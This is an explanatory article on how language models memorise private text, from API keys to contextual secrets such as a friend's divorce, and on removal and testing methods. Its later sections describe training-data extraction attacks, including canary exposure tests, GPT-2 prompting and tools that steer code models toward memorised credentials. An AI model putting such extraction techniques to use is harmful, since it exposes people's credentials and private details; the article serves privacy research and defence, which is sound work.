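# Removing sensitive information that language models memorise beyond structured personal data

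## How language models memorise text, and which sensitive text has no fixed format

A language model is a program that answers questions, drafts letters or completes code by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and it stores some passages of that writing. Researchers call this memorisation. Most memorised text is harmless, such as a famous speech or the wording of a software licence. But web pages, code repositories, emails and chat logs also contain passwords, medical histories and private news about people who never agreed to be in a training set, and someone with access to the model can sometimes extract that material.

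Removing sensitive information from language models, or keeping it out of them, is now a research field of its own. One reason is that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the erasure of their personal data. Another is that retraining a large model from scratch for every request is expensive. Most of the research deals with items that a computer can recognise by their format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but a lot of sensitive information has no fixed format.

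### From predicting the next token to storing a string

Models handle text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each possible next token is after any sequence of tokens. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

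Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next in the training text becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, given everything before it. Good predictions mean a low loss. For most text a model can get there with general regularities, such as grammar, common phrases and the usual layout of a program, because millions of other sentences share them.

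A random string has no patterns that a model could use to predict it. Suppose the training data contain a secret key of 32 characters, each drawn at random from sixteen possible digits, and for simplicity that each character is one token. A model that has not stored the key can do no better than give each correct character a probability of 1/16. Its loss, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, is 4 bits per character, or 128 bits for the whole key. A model that has stored the key and gives each correct character a probability of 0.99 has a total loss of less than half a bit. Rules of grammar or programming cannot close that gap, so the model's weights have to encode this particular key.

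A string that appears once among hundreds of billions of tokens may leave nothing that anyone can recover, but repetition makes recovery much more likely. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text into which they had inserted chosen passages a known number of times. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a model memorises a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than when it appears once in a large one. Rare private text is still at risk. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that models are especially likely to memorise atypical passages, which are also more likely to be private.

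A language model does not store its training text as separate records at known addresses, as a database does, so a secret cannot be removed by deleting its record. According to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build a model typically do not know which information it retains or where in the weights that information is.

### Reproducing a text and revealing what it says

The usual definition of verbatim memorisation cuts a passage of training text in two, a prefix p and a continuation s. In the version given by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, a study of models that write code, a model has memorised s if there is some prefix p such that

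- p followed by s occurs in the training data, and
- after p, the model gives s a higher probability than any other continuation.

One example is a copyright line at the top of a source file, with a year, the name Daniel and then Daniel's email address. If the model receives the line up to and including the name and produces the address, it has memorised the address.

A model's ability to produce a passage does not by itself show that it memorised the passage. A capable model will repeat any sentence a user asks it to repeat, even one that was not in its training data, and it can complete many short phrases because they are predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore require a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Producing a training passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model gives that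 passage a higher probability than predictability alone would explain. They also warn that a model may have memorised a passage even if a given prompt fails to produce it.

The comparison is almost unnecessary for a random 32-character key, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance, but it matters a great deal for ordinary prose. If a model completes "my sister is getting" with "divorced", it may have memorised somebody's message, or the phrase may be common.

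The definition also misses many cases in which a model reveals what a passage said without repeating it exactly. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped a model from producing word sequences found in its training data, but the model still produced near copies with a changed comma, a misspelling or a synonym.

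Those outputs still stayed close to the original wording, but models can also memorise facts whose wording varies much more. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies instead of identical copies, and could still recover the personal details by asking for them in new ways. When the biographies appeared many times, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger model when it was trained on paraphrases than when it was trained on identical copies. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models acquire facts, is based on a similar observation that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that contains it.

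Evidence also suggests that verbatim memorisation is not always the worst case for leakage. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic biographies, turned them into chat models and then tried to extract the details in several ways. Models that were better at verbatim memorisation did not necessarily leak more in conversation, and a smaller model could leak more readily than a larger one if it was better at using the information it had learned.

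A test for a secret therefore has to check both whether the model reproduces the training text and whether it reveals what the text says. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) tested both with invented drug names planted in the records of fictional patients. One probe gives the model a patient's record up to the point where the drug appears and measures how probable the drug's name is as the continuation. The other names the patient and asks which drug beginning with a certain letter that patient takes. For someone removing a secret, both count as memorisation, because either result shows that the model has stored particular training text.

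### Three kinds of sensitive text

**Structured personal data** are personal details with a recognisable format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. US Social Security numbers have nine digits in a standard grouping, so a few lines of code can find most of them in a terabyte of text.

**Formatted secrets** are non-public strings that have a recognisable format but need not describe a person. The standard example is an API key, a long code that one program uses to prove to another that it may use a service. Private cryptographic keys are also formatted secrets. Chu and colleagues list such credentials among the data that code models memorise from public repositories, where programmers leave them by accident.

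**Contextual secrets** are information in ordinary prose that is sensitive because of whom it concerns and who was meant to know it. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man in a mental health crisis who texts a support line. They also cite the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies that some 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publishing. Confidential business prose is another example, such as a memo that says "We close the northern plant in March unless the bank extends the loan." The sentence uses only common words and names no one, but it could be very valuable to a competitor before the announcement and of little value a week afterwards.

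The boundaries between these kinds are not perfectly sharp, because format depends on how someone writes the information down. Brown and colleagues give the example of an email address spelled out as "first initial last name at gmail dot com", which no longer looks like an email address.

Zhao and colleagues planted invented drug names, and the cleaning tool they used left them in place. The tool replaces names, phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses with placeholders. It worked as designed, because a drug name, though a short, definite string, is not an identifier. But what a patient takes is still the sort of information in a medical record that is supposed to stay private.

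### An API key and a divorce

Two cases make the difference concrete.

For example, a developer writes an API key into a configuration file so that a program can log in to a paid service. Other people copy the file into several code repositories, and a company trains a model on all of them. The repetition makes the model more likely to memorise the key. But the key is the same string in every copy, so the developer can search the training data for it, count the occurrences and test the model by supplying the lines that come just before it. This leaves little room for argument about what "removed" would mean.

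The other case comes from Brown and colleagues. Alice messages her friend Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob replies by asking about custody of her children. In a separate conversation without Alice, Bob tells Charlie the news. If all of these messages end up in a training set, deleting everything Alice wrote still leaves two that reveal her divorce, although Bob's question about custody does so only by implication. It is not obvious which text counts as part of the secret.

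These messages convey the same information in different words, so a tool that looks for duplicate text will find none. The experiment with paraphrased biographies suggests that a model can still piece the fact together from differently worded mentions. The comparison is loose, though, because those biographies stated the details outright and the strongest results came from facts that appeared far more than three times.

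### What can be done, and when

The available remedies differ first of all in when they apply.

Before training, developers can sanitise the data by finding sensitive passages and deleting, masking or rewriting them. They can also deduplicate it by removing repeated copies of the same passage, which lowers the risk that the model will memorise text that appeared many times.

Developers can change the training procedure so that the model retains less of any single passage. The best-known method is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much adding or removing one record can change the finished model.

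Once a model exists, both approaches come too late unless its owner is willing to train it again, as Chu and colleagues note. Two remedies then work on the weights directly:

- Model editing calculates a change to selected weights so that a given prompt no longer produces a given output.
- Unlearning trains the model further, with the aim of making it behave as if it had never seen certain data.

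Finally, an operator can add output controls while the model is in use, such as a filter that blocks certain responses. These controls don't change the model's weights. Lemley and Cooper point out that a public service may never return a text that its underlying model has memorised. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), discusses data cleaning, differential privacy and unlearning as the main ways to reduce memorisation. Editing and output controls matter most to someone who has a finished model and needs to deal with one specific secret.

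Nearly all of these remedies require the user to specify what to remove. A sanitisation tool needs a pattern or category to look for, and a filter needs to be told what to block. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of pairs, each containing a prompt and the private item that the model produces after it, and replaces the item with a harmless dummy such as "mail@domain.com". Differential privacy is the main exception. It needs no description of the secret, but somebody must still decide what counts as one record, and Alice's news is spread over messages by more than one person.

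The request is easy to meet for the API key, because the string is known, the preceding lines of the configuration file serve as the prompt, and a row of zeros will do as the dummy answer. It is hard to specify any of these for the divorce. The word "divorce" occurs in countless sentences that have nothing to do with Alice, and the prompts that could bring out her secret include questions about her marriage, her children, her new address and why Bob was worried about her. There is also no obvious dummy answer. "Alice is happily married" would replace a private truth with a falsehood about a real person, while a refusal to discuss her marriage might itself be a hint. Ruzzetti and colleagues concede that their method does not work on secrets of this sort. Most of the methods need either a string to search for or a prompt-and-answer pair to change, and a contextual secret supplies neither.

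## Deciding what counts as the secret

Specifying a secret such as Alice's divorce may be the hardest part of removing it, and most research skips that step. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that most unlearning methods require someone to have already chosen a forget set, meaning the examples whose influence the method should remove. Real requests are vaguer, such as a musician wanting a model to stop reproducing a song, or Alice wanting it to stop telling people about her marriage.

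Jha and colleagues study songs and books, where the requester has the exact text to search for, whereas Alice's news has no official text. Even when the text is known, it can turn up in unexpected places. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a food review. In one training corpus, exact five-word matches covered 94.2% of the song, and the matching passages came from at least 147 documents.

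### Context, wording and audience

Brown and colleagues hold that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals a secret in the right contexts and to the right people. Anyone who applies that standard has to know what information the secret contains, where people may share it, and who already knows it, a group the paper calls the in-group. Brown and colleagues argue that readers can seldom work out any of this from a text alone.

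A crisis counsellor may not pass on what a client has texted, except to tell the emergency services if the client poses a danger to somebody. A private person's phone number is sensitive, while a company's is harmless even though the digits look alike.

Wording is also an unreliable guide to whether text contains a secret. "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" can reveal Alice's divorce without naming her. People also coin new words for a topic, sometimes to get past keyword filters. A secret can be repeated many times and remain private, as when staff send each other a company credit card number for years.

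The in-group often has no clear edge. Brown and colleagues found an email in the Enron corpus, a public collection of messages from the energy company of that name, in which an employee passes on his wife's Social Security number to arrange insurance. She did not work there. Some people confide only in a family group chat, while others tell a large support forum the same sort of thing, so no number of listeners marks the point at which a fact stops being private. (This is also the core of their objection to differential privacy, whose guarantee weakens as more people's data contain the same fact.)

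Secrets can be sorted by four properties: whether the secret has a format, how many people own it, how many know it, and whether those who know it may discuss it among themselves. A password file and a search history each have one owner and one person who knows the contents, but only the password file has a format. A developer who posts a phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub shares a formatted item with an unlimited audience, though still for a particular purpose. A format makes an item easier to find, but it doesn't determine who may know it.

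The Panama Papers are an extreme case of a secret with no set format, more than a hundred owners and more than a hundred people who knew it. Euronews' *Panama Papers* (2016) gives the number of reporters as about 370, from nearly 80 countries, somewhat more than Brown and colleagues' 300. A model trained on the reporters' emails during the investigation could have memorised the names of suspects and sources, and deduplication would have helped as little as with Alice's messages.

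What counted as secret in this case also changed over time, so a removal request written in March 2016 would have needed rewriting by May. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that ran the investigation, began publishing on 3 April 2016. It refused to release personal data en masse, and its account still describes the source as anonymous. Anyone may now see some of the information, only the reporters may see some of it, and the source's name should probably never come out.

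Brown and colleagues argue from examples rather than measurements, and part of their case is out of date. In 2022 they doubted that software could connect a question about custody with a divorce, but current language models do this easily. Their point about missing context has held up better, because no reader, however capable, can find information that a message doesn't contain.

### Alice's messages, one by one

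If the model's developer deletes only what Alice wrote, Bob's question about custody and his message to Charlie remain. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie. A search for conversations that include Alice will not find that message, because she took no part in Bob's conversation with Charlie.

Brown and colleagues tell the story in two different ways. In their diagram, Bob tells Charlie about the divorce in a conversation without Alice. In their table of examples, Alice has texted both friends about the divorce herself, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Bob's message could be worded identically in both versions, but it may be a breach of confidence in the first and a conversation between two friends worried about Alice in the second.

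The messages are only samples of what people might write, so a removal request has to cover statements. In rough order, from the secret itself to the harmless:

1. Alice is getting divorced.
2. Alice's marriage is over, or she and her spouse are splitting up.
3. "She's getting a divorce", where the rest of the conversation shows that "she" is Alice.
4. Alice may have to fight for custody of her children.
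5. Alice is single now.
6. Alice has moved to a smaller flat.
7. Alice has children.
8. Courts decide custody when parents cannot agree.

A reasonable person would probably stop after the fifth statement. The test is whether someone who hears only a given statement and knows what Alice's acquaintances generally know about her would conclude that her marriage has ended. "Single" meets this test if they know she was married. The smaller flat doesn't, because it has too many other explanations. Forbidding the last two would remove a harmless fact about Alice and a useful fact about the law without hiding much.

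The fifth statement is the one people will argue about. Brown and colleagues raise it but leave it unresolved. In a year, Alice may be happy to tell people she is single.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The idea of a right context comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting. She rejects the view that privacy means secrecy. Patients tell doctors about their illnesses and tenants tell landlords about their finances without any loss of privacy.

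Five parameters describe a flow. For Alice's original message they are:

- the subject, the person the information is about: Alice
- the sender: Alice
- the recipient: Bob
- the information type: the state of her marriage
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves: in confidence

When Bob tells Charlie, the subject and the information type stay the same, but the sender and the recipient change, and Bob may be breaking the condition. Nissenbaum suggests that norms of this sort may explain why people feel angry when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage. When a public chatbot tells a stranger, the recipient could be anybody and no condition applies.

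The parameters also help answer the claim that a fact can be shared freely once it is on record somewhere. In Nissenbaum's example, a court file may have the same contents on paper in a courthouse and on the web, but different people can reach each version, under different conditions. If Alice's divorce is recorded in an open court file, a model's owner who argues that the news is already public will have to compare who can get it from the model, and under what conditions, with who can get it from the file.

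Under the theory, someone writing a removal request has to decide which flows of information are sensitive, rather than which words are. This is simpler for a model that anyone may use, because the only flow to judge is from the model to an unknown person. A hospital's internal model is harder to deal with because a ward doctor and a billing clerk may be entitled to different answers.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, object that language-model research uses Nissenbaum's vocabulary but omits much of her theory. They checked nine works against the theory's four tenets. Seven specified all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others measured things like leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of regulations. None used real social norms, and most substituted laws or survey answers. None applied the theory's last step, which is to judge whether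 a new flow that breaks a norm might still be legitimate, given who gains, who loses and what the setting is for.

Legality and personal opinion can both mislead as tests of whether sharing information violates privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that photographing someone on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. US doctors must report certain diseases, and this serves public health even though some patients may find it inappropriate.

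Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, call contextual integrity "a distant ideal". They observe that existing tools rely on fixed norms taken from legal codes, crowds or the developers' judgement, and so work poorly when expectations change. They discuss what users type into chatbots and expressly exclude the extraction of training data. They also draw several arguments from Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, so the two papers are closer to one objection than to two independent ones.

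The objection is sound, but the parameters are still useful. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework can serve other purposes, as long as nobody claims that this preserves privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. On those terms, a removal request can use the five parameters as a checklist. A person still has to judge who may know the secret, ideally with Alice's own account of whom she told and on what understanding.

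### When harmless pieces combine

A list of forbidden statements also assumes that harm comes from single statements. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, dispute this. In their everyday example, a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. They call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

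- each step is lawful by itself
- the harm would not have happened without every one of the steps
- the whole chain moves information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting or a law protecting the information, and with a real effect on the person

Their main case is a cancer survivor who is legally allowed to withhold the old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot whose memory feature is on about a fear that the cancer will return. Later the same chatbot helps with an insurance questionnaire, drafting answers that don't mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. A filter that blocks the word "cancer" would not have caught any of these answers.

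This is a legal argument without experiments, and the information travels through a chatbot's memory feature, not through trained weights. KC and colleagues also discuss the objection that not every step was lawful, because the chatbot's reuse of the earlier conversation already breaks the European rule that limits data to its declared purpose. Either way, a list of forbidden items fails in this case, because it checks items one at a time and each one passes.

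Facts can also combine more directly. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), a paper on systems in which several AI agents work together, uses the term "compositional leakage" for answers that look innocuous individually but can reveal a sensitive attribute when combined. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as one of logical deduction. A model that has lost the fact "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" may still retain the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. The lost fact follows from these two under the paper's rules for family relationships.

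Let K be the set of facts a model knows, R a set of rules of inference, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K under those rules. Removing a set of facts U hides a target fact k only if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

that is, only if k no longer follows from what remains. To spare the rest of the model's knowledge, U should be minimal, so that putting back any part of it would make k deducible again. But there is often more than one minimal set. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and looked for minimal sets. For more than half of the facts they tested, they found between 6 and 17.

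Somebody therefore has to choose which facts to remove. Suppose a model knows that Alice married two years ago and that she is single now. Removing either fact blocks the inference that her marriage ended. Her colleagues probably came to the wedding, so the sensible choice is to remove "single", but that choice depends on a judgement about Alice's life that no algorithm will supply. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the same task as working backwards from the target to the premises that support it and deciding which of them to remove.

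Wu and colleagues' family-tree experiment uses strict rules of inference, but in ordinary prose a smaller flat, a family lawyer and a cancelled holiday only suggest a divorce. A removal request that covered every such fact would forbid most of what anyone could say about Alice. The list of forbidden items therefore can't be complete, and it needs a rule for when to stop. One workable rule is to add a combination of facts only if the model has learned all of them and an ordinary reader would infer the secret from them.

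### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues argue, more radically, that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public, both now and in the future. Users could then adapt a copy of the model to their own private text, as long as nobody else used that copy.

The rule would exclude private chats and emails, but also much of the open web: leaked email archives, copied and pasted conversations, posts that expose a person's private details, and social media posts meant for friends. This would be a large change in practice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six leading developers' privacy policies, found that five acknowledge training on publicly available internet data, and that OpenAI and Meta say such data may include personal information.

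Some of the text in web archives was plainly never meant for publication. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy is about more than memorisation, cites a count of roughly 12,000 working API keys and passwords in one web archive from December 2024. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) adds that information is not legally "publicly available" just because a scraper can reach the page.

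The difficulty is knowing whether a text was intended for the public. Legislation, press releases and encyclopaedia articles are by nature written for the public, but a forum post may not be, and Brown and colleagues note that people sometimes make posts public by accident. The author's intent is also not enough, because someone who publishes a stranger's home address certainly intends the public to see it. The test would have to consider the intent of everyone the text concerns, and in Alice's case Bob cannot answer for her or her spouse. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about consent, which for a secret held by several people would have to come from all of them.

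The public might welcome a stricter rule. In a survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), 90% of 212 members of the public and 64% of 76 AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted public material without consent. This is weak evidence about privacy, because the question was about copyright and the respondents came from mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange.

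Critics could object that the rule would leave too little training data, since Brown and colleagues themselves report that large training sets are essential to a model's performance. A follower of Nissenbaum could add that the rule relies on the division between public and private that her theory was meant to replace. For example, a hospital that trains a model on its own records, for its own doctors, may not break any norm of healthcare.

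I think the combination problem is the more serious objection in practice. A collection of only public text can contain a wedding announcement and a later profile that calls Alice single, which together suggest that her marriage ended.

 

The rule also comes too late for anyone whose model is already trained. It makes most sense as a default for new training data, where it would have kept out all the messages about Alice.

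### A specification for Alice's divorce

A usable removal request needs more than a list of sentences. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) defines the ideal forget set as the actual training passages plus every paraphrase that carries the same information. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) requires a stated scope and a description of how the model should respond, because a model that has only learned what to avoid may produce gibberish.

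The request also has to specify what the model should keep. Jha and colleagues gave an unlearning method the exact passages to suppress and tested it on six models. The number of passages the models could still reproduce fell by 99.4% on average for the chosen works, but also by 86.3% for works they were supposed to keep. The works were songs and books, but nothing suggests that a person's private life would be easier to isolate.

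For Alice, the request could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| The fact | Alice is getting divorced, as of the date of the messages. |
| Its subject | Alice, with enough detail to tell her apart from other people of that name. The fact also concerns her spouse and children. |
| Known wordings | Alice's message to Bob, Bob's message to Charlie, and paraphrases of both, including those that use "she" or a nickname. |
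| Implied statements | Bob's question about custody, and "Alice is single now". Her new flat and the existence of her children stay out. |
| Permitted audiences | Bob, and Charlie if Alice told him herself. No user of a public model. Alice can change this entry if she announces the news. |
| What must remain answerable | Questions about Alice's job and other harmless facts, about other people's divorces, and about divorce law. Asked about her marriage, the model should answer as it would for a private person it knows nothing about. |

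For an API key, the same form needs little more than the string, its owner and the systems that may use it, because a key has no paraphrases to collect and usually can't be inferred from other information.

The form combines requirements from separate works, none of which tested it as a whole. It also creates a risk, because Alice's secret appears in it more plainly than in any of the original messages. Whoever holds the form should restrict access to it and exclude it from the next training set.

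## Testing what a model has memorised

An extraction test checks whether a model has memorised a specified secret by trying to make the model produce it. Another test compares the probability the model gives to the secret with the probabilities it gives to alternatives that were never in its training data. This comparison can reveal memorisation too weak to show in generated text, but it requires a set of such alternatives.

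### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced what became the standard way to measure memorisation from probabilities. They plant an invented secret in the training data and check afterwards how strongly the model favours it. They call the planted secret a canary, after the canary in a coal mine. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a format with gaps, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
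2. Fill the gaps at random and insert the sentence into the training data, once or many times.
3. Train the model in exactly the way planned for the final version.
4. Compute the probability of the planted sentence and of every other sentence that could have filled the format, and rank them from most to least probable.

The score is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

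A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.3. If the model ranks the true PIN first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 13.3 bits. If it ranks the true PIN 100th, the exposure is 6.6 bits. Someone who guesses in the model's order then needs 100 tries, compared with about 5,000 on average without the model.

The score also shows how likely a result is to occur by chance. A random PIN that the model has never seen is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of scoring k bits or more is about 2^−k. About one such PIN in a hundred scores at least 6.6 bits, and about one in ten thousand scores at least 13.3.

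In one experiment, a nine-digit canary was the most probable of a billion candidates. The next most probable candidate differed by a single digit and was about fifteen times less probable. But the canary began with 2, and the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always picking the most probable next digit would not have produced it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to detect slight memorisation of planted codes that does not appear in generated answers.

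High exposure does predict successful extraction. Carlini and colleagues trained several models with a canary drawn from about 2³⁰ possibilities and then searched for it. The search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimate can exceed the true maximum of 30 because it extrapolates from a fitted curve instead of ranking every candidate.)

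However, exposure scores are not comparable across formats. The same team trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real Social Security and credit card numbers, and extracted three of ten such secrets. They extracted a Social Security number with an exposure of 32 but not a card number with an exposure of 36. There are about ten million times as many possible card numbers, so the search had to cover far more candidates.

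### No natural list of alternatives

A PIN has a fixed set of alternatives, but "Alice is getting divorced" does not, so the tester has to write some, such as "Alice is changing jobs" and "Alice is getting a dog". With 20 statements in all, the highest possible score is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Even if all 20 were equally plausible, the true one would rank first by chance one time in twenty.

The alternatives are not equally plausible, which is a worse problem than the cap. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Similarly, a model may give "is getting divorced" a higher probability than "is getting a llama" without having any information about Alice. The tester can therefore raise or lower the score just by choosing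 odder or more ordinary alternatives.

A better list keeps the event and changes the name. The tester prompts the model with "Alice", "Beth" and other names, and measures the probability of "is getting divorced" after each. Using a thousand names raises the cap to 10 bits, and the rarity of a name matters less because the name is in the prompt. But names still suggest age and background, which affect how plausible a divorce is.

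*The Secret Sharer* comes closest to testing prose in its experiment on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was then being trained on the messages of millions of users. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words, with one or three words in the middle that could vary. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the team's search to find it. Random words have a natural list of alternatives, which is every other combination from the vocabulary, but they are nothing like a message about a friend's marriage, and nobody would paraphrase them.

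Developers who plan ahead can avoid the cap by planting many canaries written as prose. They could invent 50 people, give each a life event drawn at random from the same list of 20, and write a few messages about each person. By chance alone, the model would rank the true event first for two or three of the 50, so 25 would be overwhelming evidence of memorisation. Drawing the events at random also keeps the model's general preference for common events from skewing the result. The invented drug names in fictional patients' records, described earlier, follow a similar plan. Such a test measures how readily the model memorises news of this kind, but can't show whether it has memorised Alice's.

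### Extraction from GPT-2 and from code models

Canaries are artificial, so researchers also looked for real training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They selected 1,800 that showed signs of memorisation, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model, and found verbatim training text in 604 of them. This rate of about a third applies only to the selected passages, and the share of GPT-2's ordinary output that contains memorised text is far lower.

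Most of the 604 passages were harmless, such as news, log files and licences. But 46 contained people's names outside news stories, 32 contained contact details (half of them for businesses) and 35 contained random-looking strings. One 87-character string appeared only ten times in the training data, all in one document.

Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how much memorised text GPT-2 produced. After "3.14159", it continued with the first 25 digits of π, but after "pi is 3.14159" it gave the first 799. The team had found 273 of the memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text. None of these passages reliably reappeared when the team reused the same snippet, but nearly all did when the prompt contained everything GPT-2 had written before the memorised part. GPT-2 had therefore memorised considerably more text than the search found.

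*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested two code-completion tools, GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer, for memorised credentials. The researchers removed keys from public code files and had the tools fill the gaps. Copilot produced 2,702 plausible credentials, but the researchers found only 200 of them on GitHub, including 103 that exactly matched the removed key. CodeWhisperer produced 129, of which they found 18 on GitHub. Only two of the keys worked, and both were examples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe.

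A plausible string merely has the right format and looks random enough, while a real one is a key that somebody actually issued. Code models can invent plausible keys in large numbers, so a headline figure for "extracted secrets" means little without the second count. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, give both counts. Their tool, DESEC, uses the model's token probabilities to steer it towards memorised keys. They ran it on five code models with 1,200 incomplete code files each:

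| Model | Plausible secrets | Real secrets | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableCode-3B | 509 | 95 | 19% |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 615 | 199 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 467 | 214 | 46% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 698 | 358 | 51% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 395 | 210 | 53% |

The five models together produced 2,684 plausible secrets, of which 1,076 were real. Nie and colleagues counted a key as real if the service accepted it, or if it appeared in a GitHub search and was not just a usage example. This method would miss a real key that had expired and disappeared from GitHub, but it also counts keys found on GitHub that may no longer work. The most common kind of real key was a Stripe test key, which developers use for trial runs, not real payments.

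The gap widened when the researchers tried eight more types of key. The five models produced 1,139 plausible secrets, but only 81 were real. The researchers suspect that the Amazon access keys were mostly memorised from widely shared documentation examples.

Token probabilities helped to distinguish real keys from invented ones. In real Google keys, the model predicted the first few tokens with low confidence, but by the tenth it gave each correct token a probability above 0.9. A memorised key should produce this pattern, because its opening characters are enough to identify it. In invented keys, the probabilities stayed scattered.

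All these tests involve a deliberate search. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) also measured how often models disclose sensitive data when nobody is looking for it. They tested two versions of OLMo, an open model with published training data. On ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, at most 0.05% of single attempts disclosed an email address or phone number from the training data, and none disclosed a secret key. With prompts built from the training data itself, the figure rose to at most 0.63%, or 2.41% when the tester allowed ten attempts per prompt. These rates are based on only a few dozen disclosures in thousands of trials, so the comparison between the two kinds of prompt is more reliable than the exact rates.

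In September 2026, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, reported recovering credentials from deployed commercial systems.

### Fine-tuning, model size and surrounding text

A company is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of text, than to build one from scratch. That text is often private. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test because the tester can compare the same model before and after. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), the researchers checked that three models did not already produce the email addresses in question, then fine-tuned the models and tried the same prompts again. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh randomness. They treat their counts as underestimates because their prompts could miss memorised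 addresses.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues summarise a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) that tracked how confidently code models predicted API keys over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues linked this to whether someone could later extract the keys.

A model's size also affects how much it reproduces. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from a public training set and checked each by hand. They gave six models of the Pythia family up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of the items exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%. For email addresses, the share rose from 2.3% to 19.6%. For phone numbers, it stayed below 5% and showed no clear trend with size.

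Those tests give the model only the text that preceded the secret, but a deployed model usually also receives instructions or retrieved documents. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured how this extra context changes extraction. They computed the probability of the continuation of each of 50,000 web text passages after its opening alone, after a related document plus the opening, and after an unrelated document plus the opening.

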